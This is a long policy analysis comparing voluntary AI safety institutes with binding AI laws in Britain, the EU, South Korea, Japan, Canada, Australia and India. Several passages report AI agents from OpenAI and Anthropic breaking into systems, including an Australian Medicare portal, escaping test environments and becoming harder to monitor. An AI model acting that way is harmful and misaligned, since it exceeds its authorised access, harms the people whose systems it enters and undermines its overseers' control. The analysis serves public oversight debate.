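UK AISI publishes more than critics of voluntary testing might expect. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. The institute found that the safeguards of every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, and that protection varied between companies, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The department's summary did not name the weaker companies, which customers would have needed to know when choosing between products, and MPs when deciding whom to summon.

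The institute has also published findings about named models. In April 2026 the UK government warned business leaders in an open letter that UK AISI had tested Mythos and found it substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before. After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the institute described on its blog "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Anthropic kept working with the institute, so an institute that depends on developers' goodwill can still publish findings that are awkward for them.

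No outsider can make UK AISI publish. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham asked the institute to release its November warning about self-improving AI. A prime minister who disliked the warning could have withheld it, much as the American administration has held back CAISI's assessments. UK AISI has also sometimes been slow to answer Parliament. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for a meeting in July. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date in a parliamentary recess. UK AISI did give evidence on 13 October. A statute could have required the institute to report to Parliament regularly, regardless of what the law required of developers.

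Developers control what else is disclosed. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a private research organisation, internal data and documents to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic then had parts of the published report blacked out. When Byrne asked for the full text, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December, saying that releasing it could help competitors. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work.

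Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His offer of confidentiality addressed Anthropic's stated objection, the risk to its trade secrets. METR is not a government institute, but UK AISI gets its information on similar terms. Under such agreements, an evaluator may see a great deal while Parliament sees only what the developer is willing to release.

Governments also depend on companies to disclose accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several break-ins by their agents in 2026, but Australia's prime minister announced an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health portal. That intrusion took months to come to light, according to Neal Swaelens, a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. A duty to report within days would have helped only once OpenAI had noticed the break-in, so Swaelens also wanted companies to monitor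 agents as they run.

Of the powers that binding law can provide, the power to require disclosure is the one that voluntary cooperation has replaced least well. A government can also require disclosure without using a testing institute, as the US did under Biden's reporting rule for almost fifteen months.

### Fixes without orders

Voluntary access has worked best at getting developers to fix weaknesses that the institutes found. The science department reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between generations of models, equivalent to an increase from 10 minutes to nearly seven hours.

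UK AISI's advice probably contributed to that gain, but outsiders can't tell how much, because the companies were also improving their own safeguards. No institute has published how many weaknesses it reported, how many the developers fixed and how long the fixes took. Without those numbers, a list of successful fixes is little help in judging when the power to order a fix would matter.

No institute settled the one well-documented dispute over a repair, between American officials and Anthropic over Fable's safeguards in June 2026. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders sided with the company, but whoever judged the weakness correctly, persuasion had failed,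 and the fix came only after the models had gone offline.

### No release stopped by an institute's finding

Developers have changed safeguards before a launch on testers' advice, but there is no documented case of a developer delaying, restricting or cancelling a release because of an institute's findings.

Several releases did stop or slow down in 2026, for other stated reasons. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's policy head for Europe, told Byrne's committee that the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough" and because OpenAI had not made enough progress on alignment, or how reliably a model does what its developers intend. He presented this as OpenAI's own discovery, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The June suspension of Fable and Mythos followed a report by an Amazon researcher, not a finding by government testers.

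The closest candidate for a result of voluntary access is Anthropic's decision to postpone the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, two days after speaking with Burnham and the same day Burnham read out the institute's warning. WSOC-TV reported the delay without attributing it to the institute or to Burnham. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, which explains the decision at least as well as their influence does.

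The institutes give their results to developers in confidence, so a finding could have influenced a release without anyone saying so publicly. But ministers often mention UK AISI and boast of the flaws it has helped to fix. A halted launch would have shown its influence more clearly, so their silence about one is mild evidence that there was none. Their silence is weaker evidence that voluntary testing fails, because the testers may never have found a danger serious enough to justify a halt.

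Developers have promised to act on testers' warnings. Duff Gordon told the committee that OpenAI would immediately investigate a warning from UK AISI or the intelligence services, and could pause training or deployment or decide against a release. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if one of those bodies produced convincing evidence that it was dangerous, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Both warned that they could not always switch off a model hosted by another company. Under these promises, the developer would decide whether the evidence was convincing just as a launch was about to bring in revenue.

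### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The Ada Lovelace Institute anticipated much of this in 2024. It cited the lack of early access as proof that goodwill was not enough, and it called evaluations meaningless without a power to block dangerous releases. It proposed putting the British institute's access on a legal basis and giving the state that power.

The record supports the argument about access. Companies kept their promise late in one period and fully in another. Anthropic excluded the institute in September 2026 without publishing a reason, and the institute had no right of appeal. But UK AISI's results led to repairs, gave ministers grounds to warn businesses about Mythos and alarmed a prime minister. None of that required a power to block, so "meaningless" goes too far. The Ada Lovelace Institute's position is strongest for a case that has not arisen in public, in which testers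 find a serious danger shortly before launch and the developer disagrees.

MPs reached a similar view with two more years of evidence. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, members of three parties wrote that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". They listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to access or block a model, weak controls on models that companies use only internally, and poor protection for whistleblowers. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* had also criticised the lack of power to test and block models.

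Byrne's committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide which risks are unacceptable, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The scheme covers all four missing powers and, unlike the Ada Lovelace Institute's, would give testing and enforcement to separate bodies.

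In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Trump administration to refuse government contracts to large developers whose models fail a security review, CNA reported. A government can set conditions on its own purchases without regulating the whole market. But the threat would have little effect on a company that earns almost nothing from government, and it would not give testers access to a model that a developer preferred to withhold.

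### Candour, speed and staff

Defenders of voluntary access reply that compulsion would make the institutes less useful. They say companies talk more openly to a body that cannot punish them, agreements work faster than legal procedures, and good researchers do not want to be inspectors. British ministers came close to this view in January 2025, when they still planned a bill. They wanted to put UK AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

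There is little evidence for the claim that researchers would leave UK AISI if they had to enforce rules. Labour had been promising binding rules since 2024, and the institute still had a large technical staff two years later. This shows only that the prospect of a law did not cause a mass departure, since nobody had yet asked the researchers to enforce anything. They would not have to if a separate regulator did the enforcement, as the committee proposed.

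Voluntary agreements are faster than regulation when a company is willing. An institute can start testing as soon as it receives a model, while a regulator may have to give notice, hear objections and defend its decision in court. But there is no deadline if the company is unwilling. The first developers took about a year or more to honour the promise of May 2023, and almost six weeks passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement. A law could keep agreements as the normal route and set a deadline that applied only after a refusal.

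The most serious objection to binding law is that it could make companies less candid with testers. Anthropic opened internal documents to METR, which could not fine it, and then withheld part of the result from MPs, who might have used it to argue for a law. A company facing a regulator might hand over only what the statute listed, and secrecy rules would only partly reassure it. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked Washington for compulsory rules in June 2026, which they would have had less reason to do if they expected such rules to end their frankness with testers.

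## The European Union, South Korea and Japan: testing bodies set within a law

Britain and the American federal government have testing bodies but no law on frontier developers, while the European Union, South Korea and Japan each have a testing body and an AI act. Whether these three examples count against the critics depends on whether the testing body or the act came first, and on what the act lets officials do to a developer that refuses to cooperate.

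### A regulator that became a tester

The EU was drafting its law before any government had founded an AI safety institute. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft mainly covered uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU "scrambled to modify" the draft to deal with generative models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit.

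The Commission created its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, and the Act entered into force that August. The Act defines the office as a function of the Commission and treats any reference to the office as a reference to the Commission (definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*). The office therefore has a basis in law but is not independent of the commissioners, who also handle the EU's relations with Washington.

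The Commission gave the office the role of a safety institute only when governments were forming the international network in 2024, and the Centre for Future Generations thought the office was poorly suited to it. More than 100 days after its launch, the office still had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist. The British taskforce, which Britain had set up to do testing while it put off choosing a regulator, had published its first progress report after 81 days and listed prominent researchers it had recruited. The EU office was already a regulator but still had to learn how to test, and the Centre suggested that it concentrate on enforcement and leave the safety research to a new institution.

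### Duties on general-purpose models

The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test the models for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. CSIS concluded that the EU's rules covered more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

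The Act does not specify how a company should assess a risk or what level is too high. Those details are in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, academics and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

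Signing the Code is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act, and companies that don't sign must still comply and show it some other way. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. X accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Bletchley pledges were also voluntary, but companies that ignored them had no underlying legal duty to meet.

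Independent testing remains a weak point. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), but CSIS found no such requirement in the Act's text. The Code commits signatories to using independent evaluators, with exceptions. Routine outside testing in the EU therefore depends on a commitment that companies can decline, and the developer picks the tester. This is close to the British system, except that the Commission can step in if it doubts the results.

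### All four powers, with conditions

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It now has all four powers that an institute lacks without a law.

| Power | Provision | When the Commission may use it | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure | Article 91 | To check compliance, or at the request of its scientific panel | Requests to more than 30 companies, then further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
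| Compel access | Article 92 | If the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
| Order a fix | Article 93 | To secure compliance, or after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk | None |
| Block a model | Article 93 | Where "necessary and appropriate" | None |

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines, and the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. For an evaluation, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules would extend this access to model weights and the infrastructure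 on which a company runs the model.

The Commission's powers have limits. It must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The same article lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model without that condition, though a company would surely challenge a recall made without an evaluation. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to launch, so a dangerous model could be on sale for weeks before the Commission gathered enough evidence to act.

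The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 of the Act sets the same ceiling for withholding information or access, so hiding a breach does not lower the maximum fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* also reports a 3% ceiling for ignored requests, though Christoph gives 1% for withholding information or access.

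A company under investigation can also offer commitments, and the Commission can settle the case by making them legally binding. Lutnick's deal with Anthropic in June had a similar result, but he had to stretch an export rule to get it, while the European procedure is based on published duties.

### The first binding requests

Three weeks after the powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Most of the companies that received a request in August were therefore asked about copyright and paperwork.

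Mondaq's lawyers treat the AI Office's August requests for information as legally binding, and the text of Article 91 supports them. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), which could suggest that companies were free to ignore them. For some AI systems that the office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the same company as its underlying model, a "simple" request needs no answer, and only a false reply can lead to a fine. Article 91, which covers the models themselves, does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones.

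They date the requests to 29 August, which was a Saturday. Mätzler gives Monday 24 August, and his firm represents model providers in the EU, so his date is more likely to be right.

The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents were a harder test. Both companies reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the reports still did not give her an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. On 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. It also asked how they had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

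The reporting duty thus produced more information than goodwill alone would have guaranteed, but the record was still incomplete because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The AI Office has an advantage over UK AISI because companies must answer its follow-up questions.

In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

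### Models that have not been released

The break-ins exposed a gap in the Act's coverage, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and these agents were in tests. Some lawyers concluded that the Act did not apply. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model had left its test environment and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face.

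That reading would let the Commission act after an escape but give it little power to prevent one. It would also mean that an accident brings a model under the law, which a company's lawyers are likely to contest. Bloomberg's sources suggested a narrower argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. No court has ruled on either argument.

The outcome matters beyond these two companies. UK AISI's directors had warned Burnham about models that companies use only internally. If the exemption covers such models, regulators will depend on the developer at that stage, even under the strictest AI law in force. Virkkunen has defended the Act as covering a model's whole life cycle. Providers of models already on the EU market must manage risks continuously, but a company could still argue that an unreleased successor is a different model.

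### Thirty-eight safety staff

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, counted about 35 people working on enforcement, probably including only the compliance team. Even if everyone on the safety team were a technical specialist, the team would have less than half as many technical staff as UK AISI, and it has to supervise companies as well as study models.

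The office may gain staff. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that it was adding 38 people, but Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed those posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

The office makes up part of the difference with outside help. It put out a tender for technical help on AI safety, one part of which was for evaluating AI agents. It can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose alerts about systemic risks can give it grounds for an evaluation. Contractors can supply skills faster than a civil service can recruit them. But the office still needs its own staff to decide what to ask and to judge the answers, and few people can evaluate frontier models.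 Many of them work for the companies or for organisations that receive money or access from the companies.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the right to demand access to models, it was still building secure environments in which to test the most advanced ones itself. It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, but would not discuss particular models. There is no public sign that it had evaluated a frontier model under its new powers by December. Britain had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, despite having no power to demand access.

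The EU therefore did gain legal powers before it had the capacity to use them, as the defenders of testing first would have predicted. Think tanks, researchers and two members of the European Parliament also complained about this gap in an open letter to EU leaders signed in November, although they wanted full enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They wrote that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

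The lack of capacity has hindered the EU less than one might expect, because it could begin by demanding documents, the power that needs the fewest engineers and no test laboratory. From August 2025 the office also held technical talks with the companies, and it still treats these as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office told companies that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". This seems much like UK AISI's relationship with developers, except that the companies now know the office can replace a question with a legal demand.

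The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The reasons given in its recitals are the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

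Defenders of sequencing can cite this as a law that legislators passed before anyone was ready to apply it. But the dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. Those duties did not depend on finished standards, because the Code could supply the details, and the law gave the work to one office instead of authorities in 27 countries. Legislators can pass a law before the expertise exists if they design it to start without that expertise.

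The Commission's willingness to enforce the law may prove a bigger problem than its staffing. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different law, and Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Fear of Washington probably delayed the British bill, and in the EU it could delay a fine or a formal investigation instead. Companies would still have legal duties and would still have to answer requests, which is more than Britain requires of them.

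### South Korea: a law with a very small fine

South Korea's government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, inside a state-funded electronics research institute. Earlier that autumn, the Centre for Future Generations had left the country out of its comparison because the government had announced too little about its plans. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December, a month after the opening. The act merged several of the AI bills that members had been introducing since 2020. The Assembly had no time to learn from the institute's tests, and the institute evidently did not persuade members that they could do without a law.

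South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 allows the science minister to run a safety institute, whose listed tasks include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and criteria, working on standards, cooperating with other countries and supporting the act's safety duties. The institute therefore has a basis in law, but the minister is not obliged to keep it, and the article gives it no power over developers.

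Article 32 requires developers of the largest AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the minister. The government's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's figure and the same as in Biden's order. Under the decree, a system above the threshold is covered only if it also uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights.

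The minister holds the enforcement powers. If he suspects a breach, he can demand documents and send officials to inspect a company's premises. If he finds a breach, he can order the company to stop or correct it. An order to stop a breach could in principle interrupt a service, but the act has no general power to block a dangerous model whose developer has met its duties. It also has no provision allowing the institute to test a model without the developer's agreement.

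The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. It applies to failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea where the act requires a foreign company to do so, and disobeying the minister's order. Neglecting the safety duties does not in itself incur a fine. For a developer with annual sales of $20 billion, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, 30,000 times Korea's.

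To give companies time to adapt, the ministry then postponed even these fines until at least January 2027 and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases until then. A developer that broke the act in 2026 therefore risked official attention and bad publicity, much as if it had broken a promise to UK AISI. The minister's power to issue orders may still matter to a company that wants to sell to the Korean government or to banks, because their lawyers will ask whether it complies.

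### Japan: an act about cooperation

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing public body under the economy ministry. The institute studies how to design evaluations, contributes to standards and represents Japan in the international network. In May 2025 parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which took full effect that September. Judging by the dates, Japan is the clearest of the three examples of a government setting up a testing body before passing a law.

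The act's content does not fit the theory as well. Its main purpose is to encourage research and the use of AI. It created a strategic headquarters in the cabinet, under the Prime Minister, and required the government to adopt a basic plan. Article 7 makes businesses responsible for cooperating with the government's measures. Under Article 16, the government can look into cases where improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and then offer guidance, advice and information. The act sets no fines and gives the government no power to order a developer to open, repair or withdraw a model.

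Japan's law is not binding, since a developer that breaks its duty to cooperate faces no penalty under it. The government can still embarrass companies by naming them, or use other statutes on copyright, personal data and product safety. Japanese ministers often rely on non-binding guidance, which companies tend to follow because they deal with the same officials repeatedly. It is doubtful that a foreign developer with a small Japanese office would feel the same pressure.

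Japan's AI institute is legally separate from its AI act. The institute is fifteen months older, and the act does not establish it or define its tasks. The institute depends on government decisions and on the agency that houses it, as UK AISI depends on DSIT. It has none of the four powers.

### Whether these cases clear the institutes

The three cases show that a government with a testing body can still pass a law, which refutes the simplest form of the charge. They are much weaker evidence against substitution by effect, in which a testing body weakens demand for a law. The EU's law was nearly complete before its tester existed, so the tester could no longer weaken demand for it. South Korea's bills were years older than its institute, which had been open for only a month before the vote. In Britain, by contrast, a working institute was already reassuring ministers while they decided whether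 to introduce a bill.

Japan is the only one of the three where an institute had time to affect the decision, and its parliament passed the weakest act. But Japan had relied on voluntary AI guidelines before it had an institute, and that preference explains both the institute and the mild act, so the institute need not have weakened the act by making penalties look unnecessary. The three cases also give little support to the argument that testing should come before legislation. None of these parliaments appears to have waited for a testing body's findings before legislating, and the EU's tester learned much of its work by enforcing the law.

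### A statutory footing without enforcement

South Korea shows that establishing an institute in law can change little on its own. Its institute needs developers' consent to test a model, as UK AISI does. A Korean minister could probably also narrow the institute's remit, as British ministers did in 2025, because the list of tasks in Article 12 is broad enough to let the emphasis change. Kyle's bill would have protected UK AISI better.

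The Korean act does give officials rights to receive safety reports and order corrections, which British officials lack. Those rights come from the duties the act puts on developers and would exist without Article 12. Until the government begins to fine companies, and unless it raises the fines, the force of these rights will depend largely on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the ministry. A British minister has nearly the same leverage, and UK AISI has used it to get access to more frontier models than the public record shows for the Korean or Japanese institute. Its staff, money and early start have helped it more than a legal basis would have.

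Enforcement makes a clearer difference, even though the EU uses it cautiously. In December 2026 Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee that it would not hand over the full text of METR's report on its research. That autumn the company also faced questions from the European Commission, which could have fined it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing to answer.

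## Institutes without laws, and laws without institutes

The European Union, South Korea and Japan each have a testing body and an AI act. Canada and Australia set up institutes at about the time their planned AI laws fell through, and India chose an institute and guidelines over a new act. If institutes displace laws, the signs should be easiest to find in Canada, Australia and India. Defenders of the institutes say that expertise has to come before legislation, but legislators in California, New York and Illinois approved rules for frontier developers without creating a state testing body.

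### Canada's bill runs out of time

Canada proposed a binding AI law 29 months before it launched its institute. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. AIDA would have put duties on the companies behind "high-impact" AI systems and created a commissioner to help enforce them. Critics complained that the text left officials to define "high-impact" later. In late 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, proposed amendments to extend the bill to general-purpose systems. A House of Commons committee had still not finished reviewing the bill when he launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute on 12 November 2024.

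Eight weeks later, on 6 January 2025, Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as Prime Minister and prorogued Parliament, ending the session. C-27 and many other government bills had not passed, so they lapsed. The Commons had already spent most of the autumn deadlocked over an unrelated demand for documents. MPs could have voted to revive the bill in the next session, but Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election before they met again.

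The institute caused none of this. Champagne was promoting the bill and the institute at the same time, which he would hardly have done if he had wanted the institute in order to avoid a law. Critics have a better argument about what happened next, because Carney's government could have reintroduced AIDA and having an institute may have made it easier not to. But Evan Solomon, whom Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister, gave an economic reason, saying in June 2025 that the government would put less weight on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. Canada was also in a trade dispute with Washington at the time. The pressures that delayed the British bill would probably have been enough to keep AIDA from returning even without an institute.

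### Australia's guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, a much wider target than frontier models. In November 2025 his successor, Tim Ayres, and the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, announced an AI safety institute in a press release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, that did not mention the guardrails. They wrote that the institute would "advise where updates to legislation might be needed". They also listed among its benefits the public reassurance that critics of such institutes fear, writing that it would "reinforce public confidence in both AI and the institutions responsible for its governance".

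The government dropped the guardrails on 2 December, when it published its National AI Plan. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that regulation would "continue to build on Australia's robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks". Existing regulators would stay responsible for AI harms in their own fields. "To support this approach," the department added, "the government is establishing an AI Safety Institute". The institute would monitor and test AI and share its findings, and regulators would tell it about gaps in the law. MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) gives the institute's funding as A$29.9 million, or about $19.5 million.

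Outside commentators saw the institute as part of what replaced the guardrails. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reported that Australia would rely on existing laws instead of the guardrails, partly through the institute's work. The legal academics Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the plan "a major reversal" in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* They wrote that the government considered existing law sufficient and expected to manage any remaining risks with the institute's help.

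This is closer to trading a law for an institute than anything in the British or American record. Ministers withdrew a proposed law and, in the same document, presented the institute as support for doing without the law. They did not write that the institute made the guardrails unnecessary. Their stated reason was that existing laws dealt with most of the harms, which a government can believe with or without an institute.

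Other pressures would probably have been enough to stop the guardrails. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, had urged a pause in August 2025, three months before ministers announced the institute. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that the government had given business what it wanted. In *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, the law firm MinterEllison read the policy as an attempt to speed up investment. Australia had also joined the international network of institutes in May 2024, before Husic published his proposals, so it was likely to found an institute whatever happened to the guardrails. Without an institute, ministers would have had less to offer on safety in December 2025, but they would probably have made the same decision.

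Ministers could reply that they were setting up the institute first and leaving room for law to follow. They had given the institute the job of advising where the law fell short. Their promise that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needed more regulation faced its first test within months.

### Eleven months later

The Australian Government held its position at first. In April 2026 it answered a Senate committee that had recommended a dedicated law on high-risk AI. Its response, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response FED* (2026), repeated that established laws were the foundation and listed the institute among the government's safety measures.

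In July the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, promised national AI standards, which he expected to legislate early in 2027. Most of the detail in the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* concerned data centres, whose owners would have to pay for new power supplies and grid connections. In the government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, the same month, ministers promised to legislate a duty of care requiring AI companies to build in safety and address potential harm, and reported that the institute had begun testing frontier systems. Neither announcement would have required frontier developers to submit models for testing or report accidents.

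An OpenAI agent broke into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened in June, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australia had a testing institute at the time, but its tests did not reveal the break-in.

By October ministers were arguing differently. According to iXBT's *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), a Russian news report, Charlton said in a Sydney speech that voluntary codes are often too weak when companies are under competitive pressure, and that detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models. He wanted the government to set a standard for companies' safety processes and leave each company to find, test and document its own risks. He compared this to workplace safety law and banking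 supervision. His objection to voluntary codes also applies to the arrangement he had announced eleven months earlier.

Four days after the speech, a parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese with its early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted independent experts stationed inside the leading AI companies, and wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told the inquiry that OpenAI would support compulsory incident reporting.

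On 10 November Albanese announced that AI companies operating in Australia would have to follow "mandatory" safeguards, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported. The law firm briefing Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties. Frontier developers would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
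- identify and manage serious risks
- let independent evaluators examine their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish their safety frameworks
- adapt as the standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the institute would carry out the independent assessments. Developers would have to give access and disclose information, but the announcement did not include a power to block a release. It also did not specify which companies the duties would cover, when they would begin or what "rapidly" meant. Ministers planned to introduce the legislation in 2027.

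The committee's final report was more detailed and made 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wanted evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a company's systems, and more money for the institute. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the same requirements through the network of institutes. If other governments cooperated, that would answer one objection to national legislation, that a country cannot inspect a model kept abroad.

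Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" and said it could not happen again. He also took the American midterm elections as a sign that AI companies would lose community support without a "social licence", meaning public acceptance of what they do. He did not credit the institute with changing his mind. But the institute has a place in the planned law, because ministers could assign the assessments to a body that already existed. That is some support for sequencing, though an accident determined the timing.

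It is hard to say how much the eleven months mattered. If ministers had kept Husic's proposal, it might have become law by June 2026 or still been in parliament. The proposal was also not written with runaway agents in mind.

### India's guidelines

The Indian government had not introduced an AI bill that an institute could displace. When it was planning its institute in 2024, the top civil servant in the IT ministry said that regulation would "ideally be light touch, although harm is concerning", Sridhar reported. Ministers announced the institute in January 2025. In guidelines published that November, the government concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now because existing laws could address most of the risks. It gave the institute a supporting role in research and testing.

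India's record in other fields points to the same preference. Sridhar wrote that the government had taken a similarly light approach to telecoms and data protection, and that the data protection law gave the Data Protection Board much weaker powers than earlier drafts had. The government had no testing institute to cite as a reason for those decisions, so its attitude to regulation is enough to explain the lack of an AI law.

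Sridhar objected that an institute setting voluntary standards lets companies choose which ones to follow and moves decisions about AI out of public debate. An Indian law would at least have required a debate in parliament. Relying on institutes has this drawback even where a law was never likely.

### The five questions in three countries

| Question | Canada | Australia | India |
|---|---|---|---|
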